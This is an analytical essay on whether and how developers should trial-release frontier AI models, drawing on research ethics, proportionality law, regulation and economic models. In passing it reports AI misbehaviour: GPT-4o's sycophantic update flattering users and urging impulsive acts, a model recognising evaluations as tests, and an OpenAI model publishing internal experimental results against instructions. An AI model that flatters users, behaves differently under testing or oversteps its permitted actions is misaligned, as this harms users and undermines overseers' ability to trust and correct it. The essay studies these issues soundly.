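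### What does a comparison group add?

Many of the events a developer worries about, such as people losing money, falling out with their families or writing insecure software, also happen without the model. The developer will therefore rarely see zero cases and needs to know how many would have happened anyway.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that faced this problem. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below one in 417. But the researchers expected about 16 patients in a group that size to have liver problems whatever painkiller they got, so they also followed a similar number of patients who had not taken the drug.

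Software companies do something similar with an A/B test. They give a new version to a small group of users, usually picked at random, while everyone else keeps the old one, and then compare the two groups. Suppose 10,000 people get a new chatbot and 40 of them tell it they have stopped taking a prescribed medicine. The number means little by itself. If 38 out of 10,000 people with the old version say the same, the update probably made no difference. If only 15 do, the company should find out what the new version has been telling people.

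An A/B test shows only the effects that the company measures, and OpenAI measured the wrong thing in April 2025 when it tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the test results over their impressions.

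The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning its responses were overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, but its pre-release checks included no test for it.

The timetable was short:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI started the rollout.
- Friday 25 April: the update reached everyone.
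- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could reverse the update this quickly because the model ran on its own computers. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the reversal could not undo anything they had already done on the model's advice.

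A larger A/B test would not have helped, because flattery improved one of the scores OpenAI used to judge the update. That score was based on how often users gave answers a thumbs up, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI had also used those ratings to train the model, which probably made the flattery worse. Testing with ten times as many users would have shown more precisely that people enjoyed flattery, and the update would still have passed a gate based on that score.

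The rule of three was not the obstacle either, because the behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. A stage with 1% of users (about five million people a week) would have produced plenty of examples, but somebody would have had to read conversations to find them. Time was also a problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

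OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good. It also planned an optional early stage for users who want to give direct feedback. These users may describe problems that a thumbs-up button cannot capture, but they are likely to be enthusiasts, so the company would again hear from an unrepresentative group.

### Can old conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

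A developer with an existing product can learn some of this before it releases anything. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to test their predictions. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

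The method predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. In 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 was also much less likely to recognise the method's replayed conversations as a test than it was the difficult prompts.

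The predicted rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were on average no better than assuming the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The researchers fixed these predictions before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The largest error was for the calculator trick, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

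Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems. Running an unreleased model on real files and networks could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator could consult the original session, along with a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

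Simulations can still miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A model may also refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues, from Anthropic and other institutions, tried to address this by estimating the chance of a harmful answer to each request, even when the model had not yet given one. They then measured how the highest of these chances grew as they added requests, and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests.

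When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. Such forecasts could warn a developer well before launch, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a serious harm. They also relied on later requests resembling the earlier ones and on attackers not adapting, and both assumptions fail in a preview.

These methods weaken one argument for trial deployment because they are less intrusive alternatives, which count against a measure at the third step of the proportionality test. If a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot will produce more harassment than the last one, it can replay old conversations without exposing anyone to the new model, so it would need a better reason to use live customers.

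The strongest such reason is that the new model can do something its predecessor could not. People soon stop asking a model for things it does badly, so conversations with the old model contain few requests for what only the new one can do.

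## Who bears the risk of a trial release, and who may decide to impose it?

A developer that opens a new model to outside users to see what it can do exposes people to danger partly to gain knowledge. Medical researchers do the same, and in the United States those with federal funding must follow regulations known as the Common Rule. These regulations don't normally cover a company that previews a model with its own money, but they are an example of a carefully considered way to handle the problem.

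Researchers must normally get each participant's informed consent, which means explaining the risks beforehand and letting people refuse or leave later. They also need approval from an ethics board. East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* reproduces the main regulation, 45 CFR 46.111. The board must find that the researchers have kept the risks down, for example by designing the study soundly and not exposing anyone to unnecessary risk. It must also find that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the participants and to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result".

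A board can therefore approve a study that doesn't benefit its participants if the study will produce enough knowledge. Defenders of experimental proportionality want courts to do something similar and count what a public body will learn from a trial in the trial's favor.

A board weighing the risks of research should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. This stops a board from blocking, say, a survey on drug use because politicians might misuse the results. The rule does little harm in medicine, because a regulator will examine a new drug again before anyone can sell it. But a developer applies what it learns from a preview mainly by releasing the model to everybody. A board that followed the regulation closely could count the knowledge as a benefit of the preview, but it could not count the harm from the general release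 that a good result would lead to. In most countries, no regulator would have to approve that release.

### People who never agreed to anything

A bystander is a person exposed to a trial's risks who is neither a user nor a participant. American regulations barely mention bystanders. The US Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop on them in 2021, summarised in its *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*. Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, said there that the only bystanders the Common Rule mentions are fetuses and breastfeeding infants. Some people read the rule's instruction about long-range effects as forbidding boards to consider any others. According to *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, some other guidelines give bystanders almost no consideration, while others protect them more than the participants.

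Trials sometimes harm people who are not taking part in them. In some HIV cure research, participants stop taking their medication so researchers can see whether the virus returns. Donn Colby, a research physician, told the workshop about two cases in which participants infected their regular partners, even though the researchers had counselled those partners beforehand.

The most useful case is a proposed Zika study that experts advised against. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health asked a panel whether to fund research that would deliberately infect volunteers with the virus, which can cause severe birth defects, to speed up work on a vaccine. The panel thought the volunteers could accept the risk if they consented and stayed in confinement. It worried more about sexual partners and fetuses, because nobody knew how long an infected person could pass on the virus. It concluded that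 the risk to these bystanders should be near zero, which the researchers could not guarantee. Members of the panel later complained in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) that much existing regulation dealt poorly with such risks.

The panel also doubted that the study was worth much, because its sponsors did not plan to wait for the results. The same objection applies to a preview whose developer has already announced the public launch date.

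Holly Fernandez Lynch, who sat on that panel, later questioned the near-zero standard, pointing out that it protects bystanders more than participants whom researchers enrol without consent. American rules allow researchers to expose those participants to minimal risk, roughly the level of everyday life. She also considered a looser standard from negligence law, under which people may impose reasonable risks on others without asking. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on how valuable the activity is, whether there is a safer way to do it, and whether the people exposed can protect themselves. A judge applying the proportionality test would consider much the same factors.

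### What would these standards say about a model?

People who use a preview have agreed to its terms. This is weaker than informed consent, because few people read such terms and the developer does not yet know all the risks it would have to explain. Still, a business that joins a preview knows the model is new and can stop using it. If a criminal uses the model to defraud people, disable a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, the victims, including the hospital's patients, have not agreed to anything.

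Shah thinks unusual risks deserve more caution than common ones, because people do not know how to protect themselves from the unusual ones. Most people have some defences against fraud, even if a model makes it more convincing, but none against an engineered virus.

The minimal-risk standard is weak when a small risk falls on many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preview has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone release a pathogen that kills 300,000 people in a country of 300 million. The expected number of deaths is 300, but each resident's chance of dying is one in a million, which is less than the average American's chance of dying on the roads in an ordinary week. A board that considered one resident at a time could call this risk minimal, much as the judges in *Bridges* declined to multiply a slight intrusion by the number of people scanned. The near-zero standard has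 a similar gap unless someone specifies whether it means each person's chance of harm or the chance of any disaster.

A developer might say that the criminal, not the company, does the harm. Shah mentioned a legal idea that could support this, an intervening cause, meaning someone who acts between the first person and the person who gets hurt. But Fernandez Lynch argued that researchers must plan for behaviour they can foresee, such as an infected volunteer exercising the right to leave the study. Misuse of a frontier model is at least as foreseeable. Anthropic warned at the launch of Fable 5 that people would find narrow ways round its safeguards.

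*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes two main ways that researchers who infect volunteers can protect bystanders. They can isolate the volunteers, which brings the risk close to zero but is hard on the people confined. Or they can monitor infections nearby and check the genes of any strain they find to see whether it came from the study. A developer could similarly isolate a preview model from other people's computers, or keep records that would help trace an attack to a particular session. The records would help limit further harm but would not prevent the first attack.

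### Is every untested product an experiment?

*Police Technology Experiments* (Joh, 2025) argues that American police forces already experiment on the public without research safeguards. Joh treats any unproven use of an automated system on people as an experiment, because the police are finding out whether it works. She would apply the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, which shaped American research rules. Those principles require researchers to respect people's choices, protect their welfare, and share the burdens of research fairly.

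One of her examples is Chicago, where from 2012 to 2019 the police scored people with recent arrests on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Officers visited people with high scores at home to warn them, and were supposed to offer social services too. In 2016, 26 people with scores attended a meeting about those services, while the police arrested 280. Researchers concluded that the 2013 pilot did not appear to have reduced gun violence. Nobody evaluated the four later versions of the model.

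Chicago's police also paid for microphones that detect gunshots. Officers responded to 50,176 alerts in 17 months and found evidence of a gun offence 9.1% of the time. The sensors covered the 12 police districts with the highest proportions of Black and Hispanic residents. The city extended the contract in 2021 and kept the system until 2024. Joh would require a review before any such trial, partly to determine whether the police could test the tool another way. She would also require each experiment to have a stated hypothesis and to end if it failed.

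But by her definition, many ordinary products are experiments. Restaurants and app developers learn whether something works by selling it, and they improve it after complaints without consulting an ethics board. American regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a company can say that it only wants to learn about its own product. Joh concedes that the police don't run strict scientific experiments, because they don't assign anything at random.

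The right to demand consent also has limits. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, imagines someone deciding whether to go for a drive. Driving slightly endangers pedestrians, and staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor collapses onto the neighbour downstairs. If the pedestrians and the neighbour could each veto the risk to themselves, this person would have no permissible choice.

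These points are a better defense of a restaurant than of Chicago's police or a frontier release. A diner can eat elsewhere, the harm is usually small, and the law offers compensation. Nobody in Chicago could decline a score, and bystanders cannot decline the risks of a model. No company could pay for the worst of those risks. Making ethics review depend on whether a developer is doing "research" would also be perverse, because a developer that planned a proper trial would attract review, while one that released the same model to everybody and learned nothing would avoid it. Joh's broad definition avoids this problem because it counts an unproven tool as an experiment whether or not anyone records the results.

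Since bystanders can't each consent, Steel thinks the law should decide for them. He argues that people in a democracy decide through their government which risks to allow, so researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission. This argument works fairly well in medicine, where legislators and regulators have thought about what researchers may do, but less well for frontier models in the United States, where Congress has passed no law on their release. Congress may have chosen to permit these releases by doing nothing, or it may not have decided yet.

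### Who has to justify what?

The proportionality test does not fill this gap directly, because it applies to public authorities, but companies make most release decisions. A developer can be liable in negligence if its carelessness hurts someone, but it does not ordinarily have to show beforehand that exposing bystanders to risk is necessary. A government, however, may have to justify stopping the release. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, this arrangement favours release, whereas drug law favours waiting for evidence.

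In American law, the main obstacle to restricting a release is freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that officials would be imposing a prior restraint if they restricted a model's open release, or access to it through the interface that customers' software uses. A prior restraint is an official barrier to speech before it happens, and American courts are very reluctant to allow one. Mark and Scher reached this conclusion even though they were looking for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI. They also think that free speech law probably does not protect a model's parameters.

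A British court would put its four questions to the restriction. The US government's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have struggled:

- Protecting computer networks is an important aim, though the digital rights group EFF presents the order as part of a campaign of retaliation against Anthropic.
- Experts disputed whether the order advanced that aim. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed it had a factual basis.
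- A milder measure may have been enough, since the government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier.
- The cost was high. In a statement quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases.

The government could reply that it had to act before anyone had measured the danger, and judges often defer to ministers on national security. But the government would still have to give reasons.

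The limit on access to the GPT-5.6 preview was meant to protect bystanders, but the government also helped choose which individual companies could join. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes such decisions as a shift of power from technology companies to the state. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight."

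On 1 August, officials finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the government still had not published the framework.

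If these were binding British rules, they would fail the legality requirement, because people cannot foresee how a secret rule will affect them. The US government can say that participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* offers a better defence of secrecy, that attackers would learn from published criteria what officials check and what they miss. But the government could keep its tests secret and still publish who conducts the reviews and how long they take. More than 25 organisations, including Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left, have asked it to publish the framework.

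### Can bystanders complain that the state did too little?

Bystanders might invoke the proportionality test by suing the government for failing to protect them. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must sometimes protect people from private companies and criminals. In *López Ostra v Spain* (1994), fumes from a privately run plant that treated tannery waste reached a family's home. The European Court of Human Rights held that Spain had not struck a fair balance between the town's economic interests and the family's right to respect for their home. It said that broadly similar principles apply whether a state interferes with a right or fails to protect it.

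In such a case the developer would still not have to justify its release, but the government would have to defend its decision not to intervene. The claimants would struggle because nobody can name the future victims of a model. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the court said the police must act to prevent a killing if they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person.

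The court has demanded more from states over dangerous industrial activities. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), it held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, after experts had warned the authorities. A frontier model is more like the rubbish tip than a known killer with a known target, so a European government that ignored a warning from its own testers could be in a weak legal position. Such claims are mostly unavailable in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989) that the constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence.

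### Who gets the model first?

In a drug trial, volunteers take the risk first and the public benefits later, whereas a preview of a frontier model tends to give participants a better tool before their competitors get it and to put much of the risk on people outside the preview.

Companies treat access as a benefit. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that trusted-partner status may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says that if the status becomes a real commercial advantage, the selection process may matter as much as the models.

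The best defence of giving some organisations early access to a model is that it also helps people without access. When Apple or Microsoft uses that access to fix a flaw in its software, everyone who installs the update is safer. The argument is weaker for a bank that repairs only its own systems, though its customers benefit. It does not apply to a firm that uses the model to write contracts faster than its rivals.

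Anthropic's choices mostly fit this defence, because Project Glasswing was largely for organisations that many people depend on, but it did not reach most countries. A hospital elsewhere that runs its own old software gets no protection from Apple's updates, and it will face better-equipped attackers once other developers catch up.

Small companies have also had less influence over the rules. The Next Web reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings on the framework. At the 2021 workshop, the philosopher Jonathan Herington argued that people should judge research by how it distributes risks and benefits across society, because the risks often fall on those who are already worse off. A preview for large firms would do badly by that standard if it only improved those firms' own products. A small clinic without a security team would share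 the risk but get no early fixes and have no say in who went first.

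## When is it better to wait than to learn from release?

A developer could spare bystanders the risks of a preview by holding its model back until it knew more. OpenAI thinks this is often a mistake, because developers learn much of what they need to know only when people use their models. Supporters of pre-market approval want developers to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before selling it.

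### OpenAI's case for releasing early

Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, it releases a model, studies how people use it, and applies what it learns to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends this by contrasting two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all intellectual work at least as well as people, might arrive. If AGI comes in one sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to need. OpenAI says it applied this caution when it held back GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because experience with each model helps it make the next one safe.

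OpenAI also thinks society needs time to adjust. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says a gradual transition lets people see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and lets governments write rules while the stakes are fairly low. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) adds that people have to deal with each new level of ability as it comes, which "cannot be done in a vacuum".

The company's best recent evidence is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, an OpenAI model that could work by itself for very long periods misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This small trial was successful, but it took place inside OpenAI, so it supports closely monitored use more than public release.

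Iterative deployment doesn't require a small first stage either. A company can release every model to everyone on the first day and still learn from each one, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The defence of iterative deployment also depends on small steps between models, and the step to Mythos Preview was not small. Developers learn little about an ability from a weaker model that lacked it. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and Altman expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems before going further.

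OpenAI and its critics disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said the company's account subtly favours release unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Nobody is likely to have such evidence about an unproven system.

### The case for proof before sale

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by how much harm they could do, and keep the dangerous ones off the market until their developers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. He thought criminal law and lawsuits would not be enough. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the same idea to general-purpose models and proposed approval gates at several points in a model's life.

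A developer that has to prove safety has a strong reason to pay for testing. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates that 50% to 90% of the cost of developing a drug goes to safety and quality, compared with a low single-digit percentage for AI developers. The drug figure is high partly because it includes the cost of drugs that failed, but the gap is still very large.

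Some later proposals would have the regulator step in before the model exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments start by requiring a risk assessment before a company trains a frontier model. Eventually they might require permission, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The regulator would then decide on release after independent tests, and companies that refused to cooperate could lose access to the most advanced AI chips. Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing far more computing power, and says the plan makes much less sense if better algorithms reduce that need. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours requiring approval, but recommends that governments prepare before applying the requirement to frontier models.

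Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), together with Carson Ezell. They found four places where it fits badly:

- It is hard to say what the product is, because people can adapt a model and build it into many others.
- Nobody can list the possible harms of a frontier model, let alone estimate how likely each one is.
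- The harm may spread from the user to other people.
- One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so it is unclear who should apply for approval.

They did not conclude that approval was impossible. They thought regulators should first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

The physician's essay adds that drug trials were never designed to test whether someone would use the product as a weapon. Suppose a developer wanted to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 groups with a million dollars to spend could get dangerous help from its model. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 such groups to try and fail, which would cost around $3 billion. The essay concludes that developers should narrow their models' intended uses, as drug companies do.

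These are good reasons to doubt that an agency could copy the FDA's methods, but weaker reasons to allow release without proof. A product whose harms are hard to list and can spread to people who don't use it seems to need more evidence than a drug does.

### Approval in American politics

In May 2026 the White House came close to proposing that new models need government approval before release. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, as saying that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". But Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models before release without being able to block them. The June executive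 order took this milder approach.

Ten days later the government forced Fable 5 off the market anyway. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval because it invites political favouritism and would be too slow for AI. But he thought that under a formal system the government would at least have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and answer to Congress.

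Members of Congress proposed several alternatives. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, relied on independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Unless such a law made companies wait for a decision, the government would still have to act in time to stop a release.

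### Does anyone have to use a technology to learn about it?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back, and they keep suffering damage. The more powerful the technology has become, the worse the damage. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely.

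In their example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, on average after 20 years. Half the sectors that had switched would then be unable to return to the old technology. By their formula, the chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The economy should therefore adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. It should take almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

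If a technology could do great damage, it should be adopted more slowly the faster it improves. When improvement is fast, a disaster does more lasting damage, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the benefits still to come. If the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax early use, or let low-damage sectors adopt when they choose and make high-damage sectors wait until a set date. Utah did something similar when it allowed AI to prescribe acne creams before anything stronger.

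However, the model cannot justify a trial, because it assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology, even if nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman think this assumption is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, which people can recognise before a technology is widespread. They leave learning from early use to later research.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that wider use makes people more likely to discover a harm. If they can stop using the technology, this favours adopting it faster, sometimes even when the odds look bad. If they cannot stop, a government that would otherwise adopt it fully should start smaller, and one that would otherwise refuse it may still want a small trial.

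### A trial in numbers

Suppose that a model would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two years. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 a year, making a net loss of 3. As in Gans's model, releasing it to everyone in the first year reveals for certain whether it is harmful. The developer has four options:

| Choice | Total if safe (70%) | Total if harmful (30%) | Expected total |
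|---|---|---|---|
| Never release it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release it, and stop after a year if it is harmful | +2 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Release it with no way to stop | +2 | −6 | −0.4 |
| Spend a year on a perfect laboratory test, then release it if safe | +1 | 0 | +0.7 |

Release has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first year whether or not the developer can later stop. That loss is worth accepting if the developer can use what it learns to decide whether to continue, but not if it must continue regardless.

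Irreversibility makes a trial much harder to justify but does not always rule it out. In Gans's model, a trial at half the scale has only half the chance of revealing the harm. Even the best size for an irreversible trial, about 39% of full scale, has an expected loss of 0.06. But if the chance of harm were 25%, an irreversible trial at half scale would have an expected gain of about 0.19.

Real laboratory tests are imperfect. If the developer can stop after release, a test has to catch at least 78% of harmful models to be better than learning from release. If the developer cannot stop, the test is worth waiting for as long as it catches more than 22%. Gans warns that laboratory tests may find only direct effects. For example, a test can show whether a chatbot gives a student the right answer, but not what happens to a school when every student has a chatbot.

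In this example, stopping prevents the second year's harm but not the first's. If the damage were 10 a year instead of 4, a trial would have an expected loss of 1.3 even if the developer could stop. A company that can withdraw its model within minutes still has a poor case for a trial if the first serious failure could start a pandemic.

### What if only the developer sees the evidence?

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker sees all the evidence. In practice the developer usually sees it first, and may want to continue when a regulator would not. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a rule that gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome when the regulator cannot predict what the developer will learn or how quickly. They assume that development cannot be undone.

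The best rule is simple and resembles a regulatory sandbox. The developer pays a fixed fee, low enough that taking part is still worthwhile, and may continue up to a hard limit, where it must stop however confident it is. It pays nothing extra for each step, so the rule does not distort its reaction to bad news. If the news is bad enough to make the developer stop before the limit, the regulator would want it to stop too.

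The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. After months without a disaster, a developer may become just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. The regulator cannot tell this developer from one with strong evidence, because both want to continue. Without a hard limit, the regulator's worst-case losses can be unlimited. However, the limit also holds back developers who are right to continue.

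A regulator can raise the limit as it learns more, but should do so only when its own view of the evidence changes. This is an argument against letting the developer alone decide when to widen access in a staged release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

### Approval, withdrawal or compensation

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares three ways of controlling a company that tests a product before launch and keeps learning afterwards. In the first, a regulator decides when the product may go on sale and when it must be withdrawn. In the second, the regulator can only order a withdrawal. In the third, the company is free to sell the product but must pay for the harm it causes.

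The best choice depends on how much a good product helps people other than its maker. If the maker collects nearly all the benefit, holding it liable for all the damage gives it the right incentives. If other people gain a great deal, as they do from a vaccine, the same liability discourages the company from testing a product that society would want tested. The regulator should then remove that liability and approve products more readily than it would if it controlled the testing itself, because strict approval also discourages testing.

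This reasoning favours lenient approval of frontier models, because they may well bring large benefits to people other than their developers, but it assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider decisions that are hard to undo, such as approving a merger, when the important evidence arrives only after the decision. They find that a regulator should sometimes promise in advance not to reopen its decision. A trial release could not work under such a promise, because its value comes from being able to change course.

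### What can a developer take back?

A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but this gets harder as people come to depend on the model. Londoño notes that such a withdrawal can disrupt businesses around the world. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning. The difficulty and disruption of a late withdrawal are a good reason to look for problems while a model has few users.

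A developer that releases a model's weights cannot withdraw them, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI says a decision to share weights should take account of how a malicious person could modify the model. In the numerical example, the developer can stop a hosted preview but not a release of the weights. Evidence from the preview is also less useful than it seems for deciding whether to release the weights, because the preview's users faced filters that someone with the weights can remove.

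Theft can make the release of a hosted model irreversible. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. None could therefore count on stopping organised cybercriminals or its own staff from stealing a model. Waiting to release a model does not remove this risk, because a thief can steal it as soon as the company has trained it. This supports Belfield's proposal to check security before training begins.

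Methods can also leak. In one of the failures OpenAI described in July, its model was supposed to share the results of a training experiment only inside the company, but posted them on a public website. Although OpenAI quickly closed the post, other people had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited it. That method was harmless, but a way around a model's safeguards would spread just as easily.

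### How Europe releases modified organisms

The European Union faced a similar problem with genetically modified plants, which can breed with their wild relatives and keep spreading after a trial ends. Its 2001 directive on their release (2001/18/EC) follows a "step by step" principle. Researchers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one is acceptable for human health and the environment. A plant might go from a greenhouse to a small field and then to larger ones. Before selling it, the company must also test it in the kinds of ecosystem it could affect. Public authorities must consent to these releases, and the company must renew its consent to sell at least every ten years.

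This is the closest precedent for a frontier model whose harm could spread, because it treats containment separately from scale. AI developers mostly define their stages by the number of users. But a model that can act freely on the internet may be more dangerous with a hundred users than a model that can only answer questions is with 10,000. Under a step-by-step rule, giving a model new tools would count as a new stage even if nobody new got access. Releasing its weights would come last, if at all, and only after the developer had tested the model without its filters.

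Containment can also fail during a trial. In 2003, researchers in Oregon tracked pollen from fields of a modified grass that a company was growing under American rules, and found that it had fertilised other plants up to 21 kilometres away. Nobody could retrieve the pollen, so the question of whether its spread would be acceptable had to be asked before planting.

### What does waiting cost?

More than two decades after the directive, European farmers were growing only one genetically modified crop commercially, a maize that the EU had approved in 1998. Political opposition was much of the reason, and the step-by-step principle did not require this outcome, but the case shows that a cautious procedure can end up approving almost nothing.

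The length of the delay matters a great deal for AI. Henry and colleagues cite an average of 12 years from a drug's first laboratory tests to FDA approval. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then, so approval at that speed would amount to a ban. A delay of a few weeks does much less harm, especially as most people can keep using an older model and lose only the improvement. Still, the improvement may be what a patient or a scientist needed. A regulator also has reason to give this loss too little weight, because people will blame it for approving a dangerous model, while the people a delayed model would have helped may never find out.

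Waiting also achieves less if somebody else is about to release a similar model. Suppose, in the numerical example, that a rival will release an equally capable model in the second year whatever the developer does, and that nobody will be able to withdraw it. The second year's harm then happens even if the developer waits. An irreversible release in the first year therefore adds an expected loss of 0.2, rather than the 0.4 it would add without the rival. Waiting is still the better choice, but its benefit is halved.

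Every developer can make this argument about its rivals. It is most convincing when other models can already do the same harm, as Anthropic found after Fable 5's withdrawal. It is weakest for the first model with a dangerous new ability, which is also the model developers know least about.

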